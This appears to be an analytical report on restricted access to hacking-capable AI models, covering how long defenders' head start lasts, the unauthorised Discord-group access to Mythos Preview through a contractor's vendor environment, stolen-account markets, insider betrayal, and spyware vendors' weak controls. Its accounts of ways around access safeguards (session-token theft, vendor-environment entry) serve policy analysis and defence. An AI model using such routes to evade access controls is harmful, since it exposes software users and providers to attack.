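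The lag also changes. In July, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025. The estimate varied by task. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a February model on short exercises but only as well as a November one on long simulated break-ins. AISI gave the second comparison less weight because it had fewer of those simulations. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to a February model in cyber skills. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. GLM-5.3 followed two months later. Z.ai's own description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, reports that its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled and attributes all the improvement to further training of the same base model. A developer can evidently reduce much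 of the lag without building a new model from scratch.

Measures of general ability are a poor substitute for tests of hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on overall ability at the start of December, about half the lag Epoch AI reports for cyber.

Glasswing's original partners therefore had a head start of roughly five to seven months over attackers who relied on open-weight models. A spy agency with its own model, or a thief with a stolen one, could have caught up sooner. Partners who joined in June had about two months less, and security teams that first got a Mythos model in October had little or no lead over attackers using GLM-5.3. Each stronger model gives defenders with early access a new head start, but only on flaws that older models could not find or exploit.

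The head start has not ended suddenly. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that AI's cyber risks began to materialise in October, with a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people in the industry named "Black October". But defenders disclose flaws too, so a rise in disclosures does not show when attackers caught up.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a Mythos-class model, meaning one about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, could find 12,000 flaws in a certain set of programs. Defenders find 1,000 of them a month, and users install patches for some share of those before attackers get a comparable model. The number of flaws closed in time is

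*flaws found per month × months of head start × share patched.*

All the others are still open when attackers catch up, including those that the defenders never found.

| Head start | Flaws found | Still open if 10% patched | Still open if 50% patched | Still open if 90% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3,000 | 11,700 | 10,500 | 9,300 |
| 6 months | 6,000 | 11,400 | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| 12 months | 12,000 | 10,800 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

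With 10% patched, extending the head start from six months to twelve closes only 600 more flaws. Keeping it at six months and raising the share patched to 50% closes 2,400 more. Three months with 90% patched closes more flaws (2,700) than a year with 10% patched (1,200). In Anthropic's open-source figures, 12% of reports have a known patch, which is close to the 10% column, and not every user will have installed those patches.

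Slow patching also creates a risk that the table doesn't show. After six months at 10%, the defenders have a list of 5,400 known but unfixed flaws, and after twelve months the list has 10,800. Anyone who steals the list doesn't have to search for the flaws and doesn't need a powerful model.

The example wrongly treats all flaws as equally dangerous. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. Many open flaws may never cause harm, so patching the worst first could achieve much more than you would expect from the percentages. The number might also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or because attackers have not yet tried the rest.

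### Does narrow access waste the time?

Critics object that a small programme leaves most defenders without advanced tools during the months when they could benefit most. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying, according to Baptista and Chen, that it wanted such tools to be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but Anthropic's estimate that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools supports the point. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to spend their effort on securing systems, assuming that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

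The usual reply is that wider access would shorten the head start. It would increase the risk of leaks and misuse, and give rivals more opportunities to train their own models on the restricted model's answers. This is plausible, but GLM-5.3 is weak evidence for it. According to Axios, Z.ai improved the model by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. If that practice was enough, a smaller Glasswing would not have delayed GLM-5.3, and the months that excluded defenders lost did not lengthen the head start.

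Wider access can be worthwhile even if it shortens the head start. With the same invented numbers, admitting more users might double discovery to 2,000 flaws a month but cut the head start from six months to four. If half of all the flaws found are patched, narrow access closes 3,000 and wide access closes 4,000. But if the same group of maintainers has to write all the patches and can manage only 500 a month, narrow access still closes 3,000 and wide access closes only 2,000, because the extra reports go into a queue and the maintainers have two months less to work through it.

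The case for wider access therefore depends on whether new users can fix flaws themselves. A company whose programmers fix its own products increases the number of flaws fixed each month. But a bug hunter who scans other people's open-source code mostly gives maintainers like Stenberg more reports to read, unless they also send a working patch.

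## How does access reach people who were never vetted?

Each added user adds some risk, but access to Mythos Preview leaked when Anthropic's programme was at its smallest. Outsiders reportedly began using the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and still had access two weeks later.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorised access on 21 April, relying on documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

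The outsiders belonged to a private Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company to reach the model through an outside vendor's system. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, noted that the group had been using the model since launch day and still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared.

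The unauthorized users seem to have done little with Mythos. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and no cyberattacks. The group reportedly said it was acting out of curiosity. These descriptions come from the group or from Bloomberg's source. The source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's records of what the group asked the model to do would be better evidence, but the company has not published them.

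Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). People familiar with the matter told Techopedia that the activity seemed to involve an external development platform, not the service Anthropic's customers use to access its models (*Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*). When VKTR covered the story, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group still had access or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since, so the date the access ended is unknown.

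Better vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have stopped this group, because the insider worked for a contractor. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, so some people who could reach Mythos Preview were not on any partner's list of users.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access too, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also said, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. The incident does make it more plausible that a skilled intelligence service could get in, since the Discord group apparently needed little more than a colleague's access and a good guess.

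### What can leak, and what can be taken back

The Discord group obtained access to a model running on somebody else's computers, so Anthropic could end that access by cancelling a login. Other kinds of leak are harder to reverse.

| What leaks | Can its owner revoke it? | What ends the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A login or access key | Yes, once the owner notices | Cancelling it |
| Model weights | No | Defenders fixing what the model can find |
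| A list of unpatched flaws | No | Patching every flaw on the list |
| The flaw that a published patch reveals | No | Installing the patch everywhere |

Revoking a login only helps once someone notices the problem, which took up to two weeks in April. It also doesn't recover anything the intruder has already obtained from the model. If the group had asked for a working exploit on the first day, they would still have had it after the account was closed on the fifteenth day.

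Someone who steals a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, can use it as freely as an open-weight model. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) describes the one later intrusion that Anthropic has confirmed in any detail. In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours and reached sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. This is Anthropic's own account, and a team that stops and reports what it has found is much easier to defend against than a spy agency with months to spend. Still, the incident suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights separate from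 its ordinary business systems.

A list of unpatched flaws is much easier to steal than a model because it is far smaller. Each open-source maintainer knows about the unpatched flaws in one project, while Anthropic knows about all the thousands it has reported, so a theft from Anthropic would do the most damage. The list loses value as maintainers fix the flaws, but stolen model weights stay useful for longer because a thief can use the model to find flaws in software that nobody has scanned yet.

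The last row of the table involves no breach, because the attacker works from a published fix. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed that an attacker can cheaply turn such a fix into a working attack. Even a defender who keeps a flaw secret until the day of the patch may have only a short time before attackers understand it.

### Microsoft's early warnings

AI developers have been running restricted programmes for less than a year, but Microsoft has been giving outsiders sensitive security information since 2008. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it sends security companies details of flaws in its products before the patches come out, so that antivirus makers, for example, can be ready to detect attacks on the day a flaw becomes public. Members sign confidentiality agreements, but attacks or attack code have led people to suspect a leak three times. In one of those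 cases, Microsoft established that a member was responsible.

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Within days, code that could crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised in the code the data packet he had written to demonstrate it. In May, Microsoft announced that it had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The expulsion kept details of future flaws from the company, but the Remote Desktop code was already public, as was the patch.

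The evidence from 2021 is weaker. Attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, in early January. Microsoft sent demonstration code to MAPP members on 23 February. A much larger wave of attacks began around 28 February, and Microsoft released patches on 2 March. The Wall Street Journal reported that some tools used in this wave resembled the demonstration code and that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. Microsoft never publicly confirmed one. The January attackers knew about the flaws weeks before any MAPP member did, so MAPP cannot have been their source. A leak might explain the later wave, but the first attackers could also have passed their tools to others.

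In 2025 a suspected leak involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, of the Vietnamese company Viettel, had demonstrated the key flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May and won $100,000. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP members had received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft released a patch the next day. ProPublica reported that attackers found a way round it and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one.

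Red Hot Cyber (2025) put the number of compromised organisations at more than 400, including the agency responsible for America's nuclear stockpile. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state-linked groups for much of the hacking. Its *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a third group, Storm-2603, that used the flaws to install ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

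The first attackers could not have learned of the flaw by studying the patch, which came out a day after the attacks began. The details may have leaked from MAPP, but they may also have leaked from somewhere else in the two months after the contest, or the attackers may have found the flaw themselves. Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP member was responsible, but has not publicly established that one was.

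Microsoft limited access anyway in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The limit applies to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which would include China. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these members now get a general written description of a flaw and no demonstration code. The change is narrower than the title of FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) suggests, and FDD, a Washington think tank, itself describes it as a limit.

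Microsoft can apply its new rule without proving that anyone broke a promise. A company that must report flaws to its government may pass on a secret by obeying the law, so expelling dishonest members wouldn't solve the problem. The rule hurts honest Chinese security companies and their customers, because it is harder to test whether a product detects an attack with a written description than with demonstration code. The description also gives an attacker less to start from, though a skilled team can still learn from a good one where to look.

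### The trade in stolen accounts

Criminals also sell access to AI models outright. In Kirk (2026), *Inside the underground market for AI access*, the identity-security company Okta describes sellers who offer 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices. One victim, a software architect, found a $25,000 charge for usage he had never authorised, and an organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Okta sells products that protect against this kind of theft, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but it also published details of the stolen data it examined.

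One of the two main ways sellers get their supply is by creating fake accounts in bulk to collect free trials and promotional credits. One AI video company received more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses. A resale service called Poison Claude hoarded $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service and used them to run Anthropic's models for its customers. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Kirk also thinks it highly probable that people in China use such services to get round restrictions on American models.

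Other sellers take over real accounts. They trick people into installing malicious software, for example by hiding it in a doctored copy of a video game. The software copies the browser's session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in. A thief who replays a token skips the login page and any second identity check there. In August someone posted a batch of data stolen this way from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta found that it contained thousands of unexpired tokens for large technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys, which let programs use a service without a person logging in.

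Identity checks should make fake sign-ups to a restricted programme much harder, since a bot can't easily produce a government ID or a year of company records. Account takeover is the greater danger. The hardware key that OpenAI requires for Daybreak Blue protects the login, but an attacker who steals a session token after login could still use it unless OpenAI also limits where sessions can run and how long they last.

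Kirk does not report finding any vetted account for sale. Anthropic sells the Claude models he names, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, to the public, so a buyer gets a cheap, hard-to-trace account but no Mythos-level hacking ability. This is only modestly reassuring, because vetted users are a tiny fraction of all AI customers, and a sample of a few thousand infected computers could easily contain none of them. Someone with a vetted login to sell might also prefer to sell it privately, since a public advertisement would alert the provider.

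### The arithmetic of many users

Lindner's remark that a leak was bound to happen has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose that each of *n* people with access has the same chance *p* of leaking it during a given period, and that one person's leak has no effect on anyone else's. Each person keeps the access safe with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them do is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, so

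*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

The values of *p* below are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real value, and a single incident in April is not enough to estimate it.

| People with access | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Even if each person has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, a leak among 5,000 people is close to certain. A group that large is plausible. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June, and Anthropic's highest tier now allows up to 25 users per organisation, so 200 full teams would make 5,000 people. To keep the chance of a leak among them below 5%, each person's chance of leaking, *p*, would have to be about one in 100,000.

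A programme that stays small can still become likely to leak if it runs for long enough. If *p* is 0.1% a month, the chance of a leak among 50 people is 5% in the first month and 45% over a year.

Some users are more likely to cause a leak than others. If 990 careful users each have a 0.01% chance of leaking and ten careless users each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 46%. Removing the ten careless users lowers it to 9%, while removing ten careful users instead would barely change it. A developer that can tell which accounts are weakest therefore reduces the risk far more by fixing those than by shrinking the whole programme. In April the weak point was at a contractor, which would not have appeared in a count of Glasswing's partners.

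People's risks aren't independent either, because colleagues share computers, suppliers and administrators. In an extreme case, 1,000 people reach a model through one vendor's system, and the only possible leak is a break-in there, with a probability of 0.1%. The chance of a leak is then 0.1%, far below the 63% in the table, but a break-in would expose all 1,000 accounts at once. Shared systems can therefore make leaks rarer but much larger. The formula doesn't show this because it counts a leak of one account and a leak of a thousand as the same event.

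The chance of at least one leak is also of little use as a measure once a leak is nearly certain. With *p* at 0.1%, going from 5,000 users to 50,000 raises that chance by less than one percentage point. But the expected number of leaks, *n* × *p*, rises from 5 to 50, and more leaks make it more likely that one reaches a criminal.

The harm from leaked access depends heavily on who receives it. The April group apparently built websites, and the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, classed the events around Mythos as a hazard because no harm had come to light. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asks readers to imagine actual criminals getting in the same way. They could have been just as likely to get access, and could have done far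 more damage in the two weeks.

Harm also depends on what leaks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leaked login does one unit of damage before the developer cancels it and that stolen weights do 1,000 units. With 1,000 users and *p* at 0.1%, the developer can expect one leaked login, or one unit of damage. A 1% chance of stolen weights adds an expected ten units. Halving that chance would prevent five units of expected damage, compared with half a unit from halving the number of users.

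## Do vetted users abuse what they are given?

Identity checks and hardware keys keep strangers out of an account, but they don't stop an approved person from misusing it. The AI programmes are too new to have produced much evidence about approved users, so most of the evidence comes from older trades: building exploits, responding to ransomware and supplying spyware to governments.

### Trusted professionals

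In 2026 American courts sent four cybersecurity professionals to prison for turning their access or their skills to crime.

| Who | Job | Crime | Money | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams | General manager of Trenchant, an exploit maker | Sold eight stolen exploit components to a Russian broker, 2022–2025 | Over $4 million promised, about $1.3 million received | 87 months |
| Angelo Martino | Ransomware negotiator | Passed clients' secrets to a ransomware gang and joined other attacks, 2023 | $10 million of assets seized | 70 months |
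| Ryan Goldberg | Incident-response manager at Sygnia | Joined ransomware attacks, 2023 | Share of a $1.2 million ransom | 48 months |
| Kevin Martin | Ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint | Joined ransomware attacks, 2023 | Share of the same ransom | 48 months |

Trenchant, which is owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris, builds exploits for intelligence agencies. The components that Williams stole were meant only for the US government and select allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He sold them to Operation Zero, which openly advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government.

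Judged by his record, Williams was about as safe as an applicant can be. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, in the newsletter Zero Day, reports that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, in a team that searched security products for hidden flaws before the government allowed them onto classified networks. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, an FBI official called his employer a "cleared" contractor, meaning the US government had approved it for classified work. It is less certain whether Williams himself still held a clearance, which the Australian agency declined to say, according to The Nightly's *Peter Williams*.

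Prosecutors said he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts. His lawyer and family described depression, burnout and money worries, while prosecutors described a growing taste for luxury. Either way, by 2016, six years before his first sale, he had joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, so a check at hiring could hardly have caught the problem.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams was a "super user" who could see all activity and logs on the network. He copied the exploits to a portable drive, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent them to the broker under the name John Taylor. In October 2024, two and a half years after he first contacted the broker, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign dealer. Trenchant had Williams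 oversee the internal inquiry, which ended with the company firing one of his subordinates. Williams signed his last contract, for $500,000, in June 2025 and sent the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. He confessed in August, when they confronted him with the evidence.

The court later ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, as Zero Day reported, but it couldn't get the exploits back. The US Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians, but kept selling. His lawyer argued that he had picked the tools least likely to cause harm, but Williams couldn't control who used them once a broker could resell them.

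Martino's job was to negotiate with ransomware gangs for their victims. Starting in April 2023, he told one gang, BlackCat, how five of his employer's clients planned to negotiate, so that it could demand as much as they would pay. BlackCat paid him for this, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*, which announced his sentence in July 2026.

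He also attacked other companies with Martin, a colleague, and Goldberg, who worked for a different security firm. The three rented BlackCat's ransomware for 20% of whatever they extorted. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, which left each man roughly $320,000. They also leaked patient data from a doctor's office. Goldberg later fled, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware*, the 30 April 2026 announcement of his and Martin's sentences.

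The Justice Department did not describe the background checks that the three men had passed. Martin had served six years in the US Marine Corps, according to Information Age, and Goldberg had risen to manager. Both histories are respectable, and a criminal-records check would have revealed a problem only if the police had already caught one of the men.

The cases involve two kinds of betrayal. Williams and Martino misused code and confidential plans that an employer had entrusted to them. In the joint attacks, the men used their own expertise and malware rented from criminals. A restricted AI model could make both kinds easier, since it supplies expertise and, when pointed at an employer's systems, a list of their weaknesses.

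We can't estimate how common such betrayals are from four convictions, because nobody knows how many insiders were never caught. But the cases do show that a good CV is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to provide certificates, published research and background checks, and Williams would probably have passed. The certificates and research are evidence of skill, and he was highly skilled.

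### Spyware for approved governments

Spyware vendors vet customers at the level of the state. The best known is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware takes over a phone and copies its contents. NSO says it sells only to government intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and that it reviews a buyer's human-rights record before a sale. Israel's defence ministry must license the export, much as it would for weapons. NSO's contracts limit customers to investigating terrorism and other serious crime, and NSO says it can suspend any who break these terms.

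The review and the licence come before the customer hacks its first phone. After that, the main protection is the customer's promise about whom it will target.

In 2021 international journalists coordinated by Forbidden Stories revealed that dozens of European activists, politicians and journalists had been Pegasus targets. One Polish target, Krzysztof Brejza, was running the opposition's election campaign when Poland's anti-corruption bureau had his phone infected. In *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), he says that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast doctored versions to discredit him.

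Poland has since changed government, and on 1 December 2026 its prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. The next day Prime Minister Donald Tusk, himself one of the targets, alleged that NSO "had full access" to the information Pegasus had collected. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that NSO did not respond. In 2024 the company had said that only its clients operate the system and that its staff cannot see the intelligence gathered. Amnesty International, which has analysed NSO's internal documents, told Starks that NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems. This does not prove that NSO read Polish politicians' messages, but it suggests that NSO stays involved in running Pegasus after selling it.

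Spyware abuse has continued despite years of scandal. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research laboratory that examines infected phones, found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. Đokić is a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) lists his case among several recent ones in Serbia. Investigators had already found that at least 14 people there, including activists and opposition politicians, were targeted with advanced spyware that year, around the time of local elections in March.

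Courts have done more than contracts to restrain NSO, but still not much. WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO over a 2019 campaign that used WhatsApp's systems to target 1,400 of its users. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The final judgment was $4,447,190, or about $3,200 for each targeted user, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). The ban worried NSO more than the money did, and the company had told the court that losing access to WhatsApp could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NSO appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in May 2026, when the press-freedom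 group CPJ (2026) and ten other organisations filed a brief supporting the ban.

The latest ruling favoured NSO. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold the company in contempt over new phishing attacks. A Meta investigator had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with features that Meta associates with NSO's testing. On 16 October she refused, because WhatsApp had not given "clear and convincing evidence", as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. WhatsApp had withheld details of how its investigator recognised the accounts, fearing that spyware makers would use them to avoid detection. The ruling left the ban in place, but WhatsApp may have to reveal its detection methods to NSO to enforce it.

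### Paragon, the careful vendor

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, presented itself as the responsible alternative. It used the slogan "Empowering Ethical Cyber Defense", according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware*. Its product, Graphite, can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything.

In January 2025 WhatsApp began warning about 90 people that someone had targeted them with Graphite. Seven were in Italy, including Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage. The year before, Fanpage had sent a reporter undercover into the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party and recorded members performing fascist songs and salutes. Cancellato made public the warning he had received at the start of February.

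On 14 February, Paragon and its Italian customers suspended the system, according to Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee. Accounts differ on who ended the relationship. According to the European Federation of Journalists (2025), Paragon said it had offered to help investigate Cancellato's case, that the Italian government refused, and that Paragon ended the contracts itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms* (2025) presents Italy as the side that cut ties.

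Copasir confirmed in June that Italian agencies had used Graphite on two activists, Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, and found the surveillance lawful. The activists dispute the reasons given. A week later, Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* presented forensic proof that Graphite had infected the iPhones of two journalists. One was Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom. The other, a prominent European journalist who asked for anonymity, had an infected phone in January and early February. TechCrunch's *Researchers confirm two journalists were hacked with Paragon spyware* noted that Italy's spy agencies were still using Graphite then. The overlap is suggestive, but Citizen Lab did not attribute either attack to a government.

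A political adviser, Francesco Nicodemo, became the fifth confirmed Italian target in November 2025 (Citizen Lab, *John Scott-Railton on a New Paragon Infection in Italy*, 2025). In March 2026, Italian prosecutors confirmed that Cancellato's phone had been hacked, which earlier official inquiries had not established (Citizen Lab, *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware*, 2026). Prosecutors have also sent Paragon requests for information through Israel. By June, more than a year into the investigation, the company had not answered (Violante, *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*, 2026).

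Paragon's record is better than NSO's in one respect, because it says it gave up a paying customer in a Western democracy. But it did so only after the warnings had become public, and its silence towards prosecutors fits badly with its slogan.

### Why did the controls fail?

The vendors earned their money from the customers they were supposed to police. A company that sells only to governments has few possible buyers, so suspending one is expensive. Investigating one is also risky, because a vendor that finds abuse must either give up the contract or knowingly continue it.

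If NSO cannot see what its customers collect, as it says, it will struggle to notice when they spy on an opposition politician, and if it can, it has to explain why it did not act. Amnesty complained to Starks that governments themselves have to rely on vendors' assurances about who can see what, without an independent audit. Amnesty had earlier found evidence that Intellexa, which sells the rival spyware Predator, could access its customers' systems remotely.

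Vendors' screening cleared some customers who went on to target journalists. Vendors could fairly answer that the public cases exaggerate how often screening fails, though by an unknown amount. A government that NSO turned away in 2020, for example, never got Pegasus and never made the news.

The contracts also banned unlawful surveillance, but that means little when the state doing the surveillance decides what is lawful. Copasir's finding may be correct, and elected oversight of spies is better than none, but a vendor would find it hard to overrule a parliamentary committee on its own country's law. Rijtano found that victims in Spain and Hungary could not even learn who had spied on them or why, because the authorities invoked national security.

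Greece came closest to punishing anyone. In February 2026, a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa over the use of Predator spyware, the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. It took Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist spied on with Predator, almost five years to get that ruling. The sentences are suspended while the executives appeal, and the people who ordered the surveillance have not been identified.

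Nearly every case came to light because someone outside the arrangement investigated. Journalists exposed Pegasus in 2021, WhatsApp warned Paragon's targets, and Citizen Lab worked with local researchers to find the infections in Serbia. Even at Trenchant, the first warning came from the FBI, not the company's own monitoring. Such detection is patchy because Android phones keep few logs and Paragon tried to delete its traces, so some victims may never get proof.

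International rules have not filled the gap. In 2023 the European Parliament called for notifying people after surveillance, an EU fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine phones. Three years later, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the committee behind those proposals, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done". Britain and France launched a broader effort, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024, and a group of states endorsed its code of practice in Paris in April 2025. The code covers how states regulate the trade in hacking tools and how they use the tools themselves, but it is voluntary.

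### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Most vetted users of a cyber model have a more innocent purpose than a spyware customer. Pegasus exists to get into other people's phones, so proper and abusive uses differ only in the target. A software company scanning its own code isn't targeting anyone else. One of its employees might abuse their position, as Martino did, but the company itself would gain very little from misusing the model.

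The provider can also see more of its customers' activity than NSO claims to see. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider, which can keep it, check it for signs of an attack and close the account. Unlike NSO, the provider can't credibly say it had no way of knowing about abuse, unless it has agreed not to keep records.

Logs would have missed much of what Williams did, though. A vetted researcher might ask a model to look for flaws in a web browser and get one, with a working exploit. She could then report it to the browser's maker or sell it to a broker. The logs would be identical in both cases, because the sale would happen outside the conversation with the model.

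Brokers offer large sums for exploits. In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits, and it agreed to pay Williams $240,000 for his first tool. The GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, but they started from published fixes, whereas brokers pay for flaws that the software's maker hasn't found. Prices may also fall as models make exploits more plentiful. Even so, a dishonest user could make a large profit on a flaw that cost relatively little to find.

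Such a user may well avoid a vetted account, because Anthropic or OpenAI knows the account holder's real name and may have a record of every request. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with any provider. If criminals reason this way, they will risk using a vetted account only for work that open-weight models can't yet do. Abuse would then be rarer but concentrated on the most dangerous capabilities.

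Williams kept selling even though he knew that the FBI was investigating, which counts against relying on deterrence. But he was the vendor's employee rather than its customer, and he could read its logs and oversaw its inquiry. No customer of an AI company has that power. His closest counterpart would be someone inside an AI company or one of its suppliers, such as the contractor's worker through whom outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April.

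The resemblance to spyware is strongest when the customer is a government. Williams's old agency in Australia both protects the country's networks and breaks into foreign ones, as America's National Security Agency does. Zero Day suggested that flaws his evaluation team found while checking products for defence could have gone to the agency's own hackers. An agency with a restricted AI model could do the same on a larger scale, scanning widely used software to protect its own systems but keeping the best flaws secret and using them for espionage. It might well consider this lawful, even though the software's other users would be less safe than if it had reported the flaws.

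A contract with the agency can forbid offensive use, but NSO's contracts also restricted use. Unlike NSO, an AI company may be able to check compliance itself, if the agency uses a hosted model and lets the company keep the agency's requests. An intelligence agency has good reasons to refuse, because its requests could reveal which systems it is worried about or hopes to enter.

Like NSO, AI companies both sell a product and police its use. Unlike NSO, they sell mostly to the general public and ordinary businesses, so expelling a small security firm costs them almost nothing. Expelling their own government would be harder, because it is a customer that can also regulate them, as it did with June's export-control order. The government also helps Anthropic vet applicants for the highest tier, but Anthropic has named no outside body that vets American agencies.

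Outsiders have a harder time tracing misuse of AI than misuse of spyware. Citizen Lab can identify Pegasus because the same product leaves recognisable traces on many phones. An exploit written by a model may look like one written by a person, and a victim who finds it would have no particular reason to contact Anthropic or OpenAI. The best evidence would be in the provider's logs, which Citizen Lab can't examine.

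In the best-documented incidents around the AI programmes so far, outsiders got in. None involves a vetted customer using a restricted model to attack someone. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic announced Glasswing just eight months ago, and Williams sold exploits for two and a half years before his employer heard of a leak. If either AI company has already expelled a vetted user for abuse, the public might not know unless the company announced it.

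## Which technical and contractual safeguards work?

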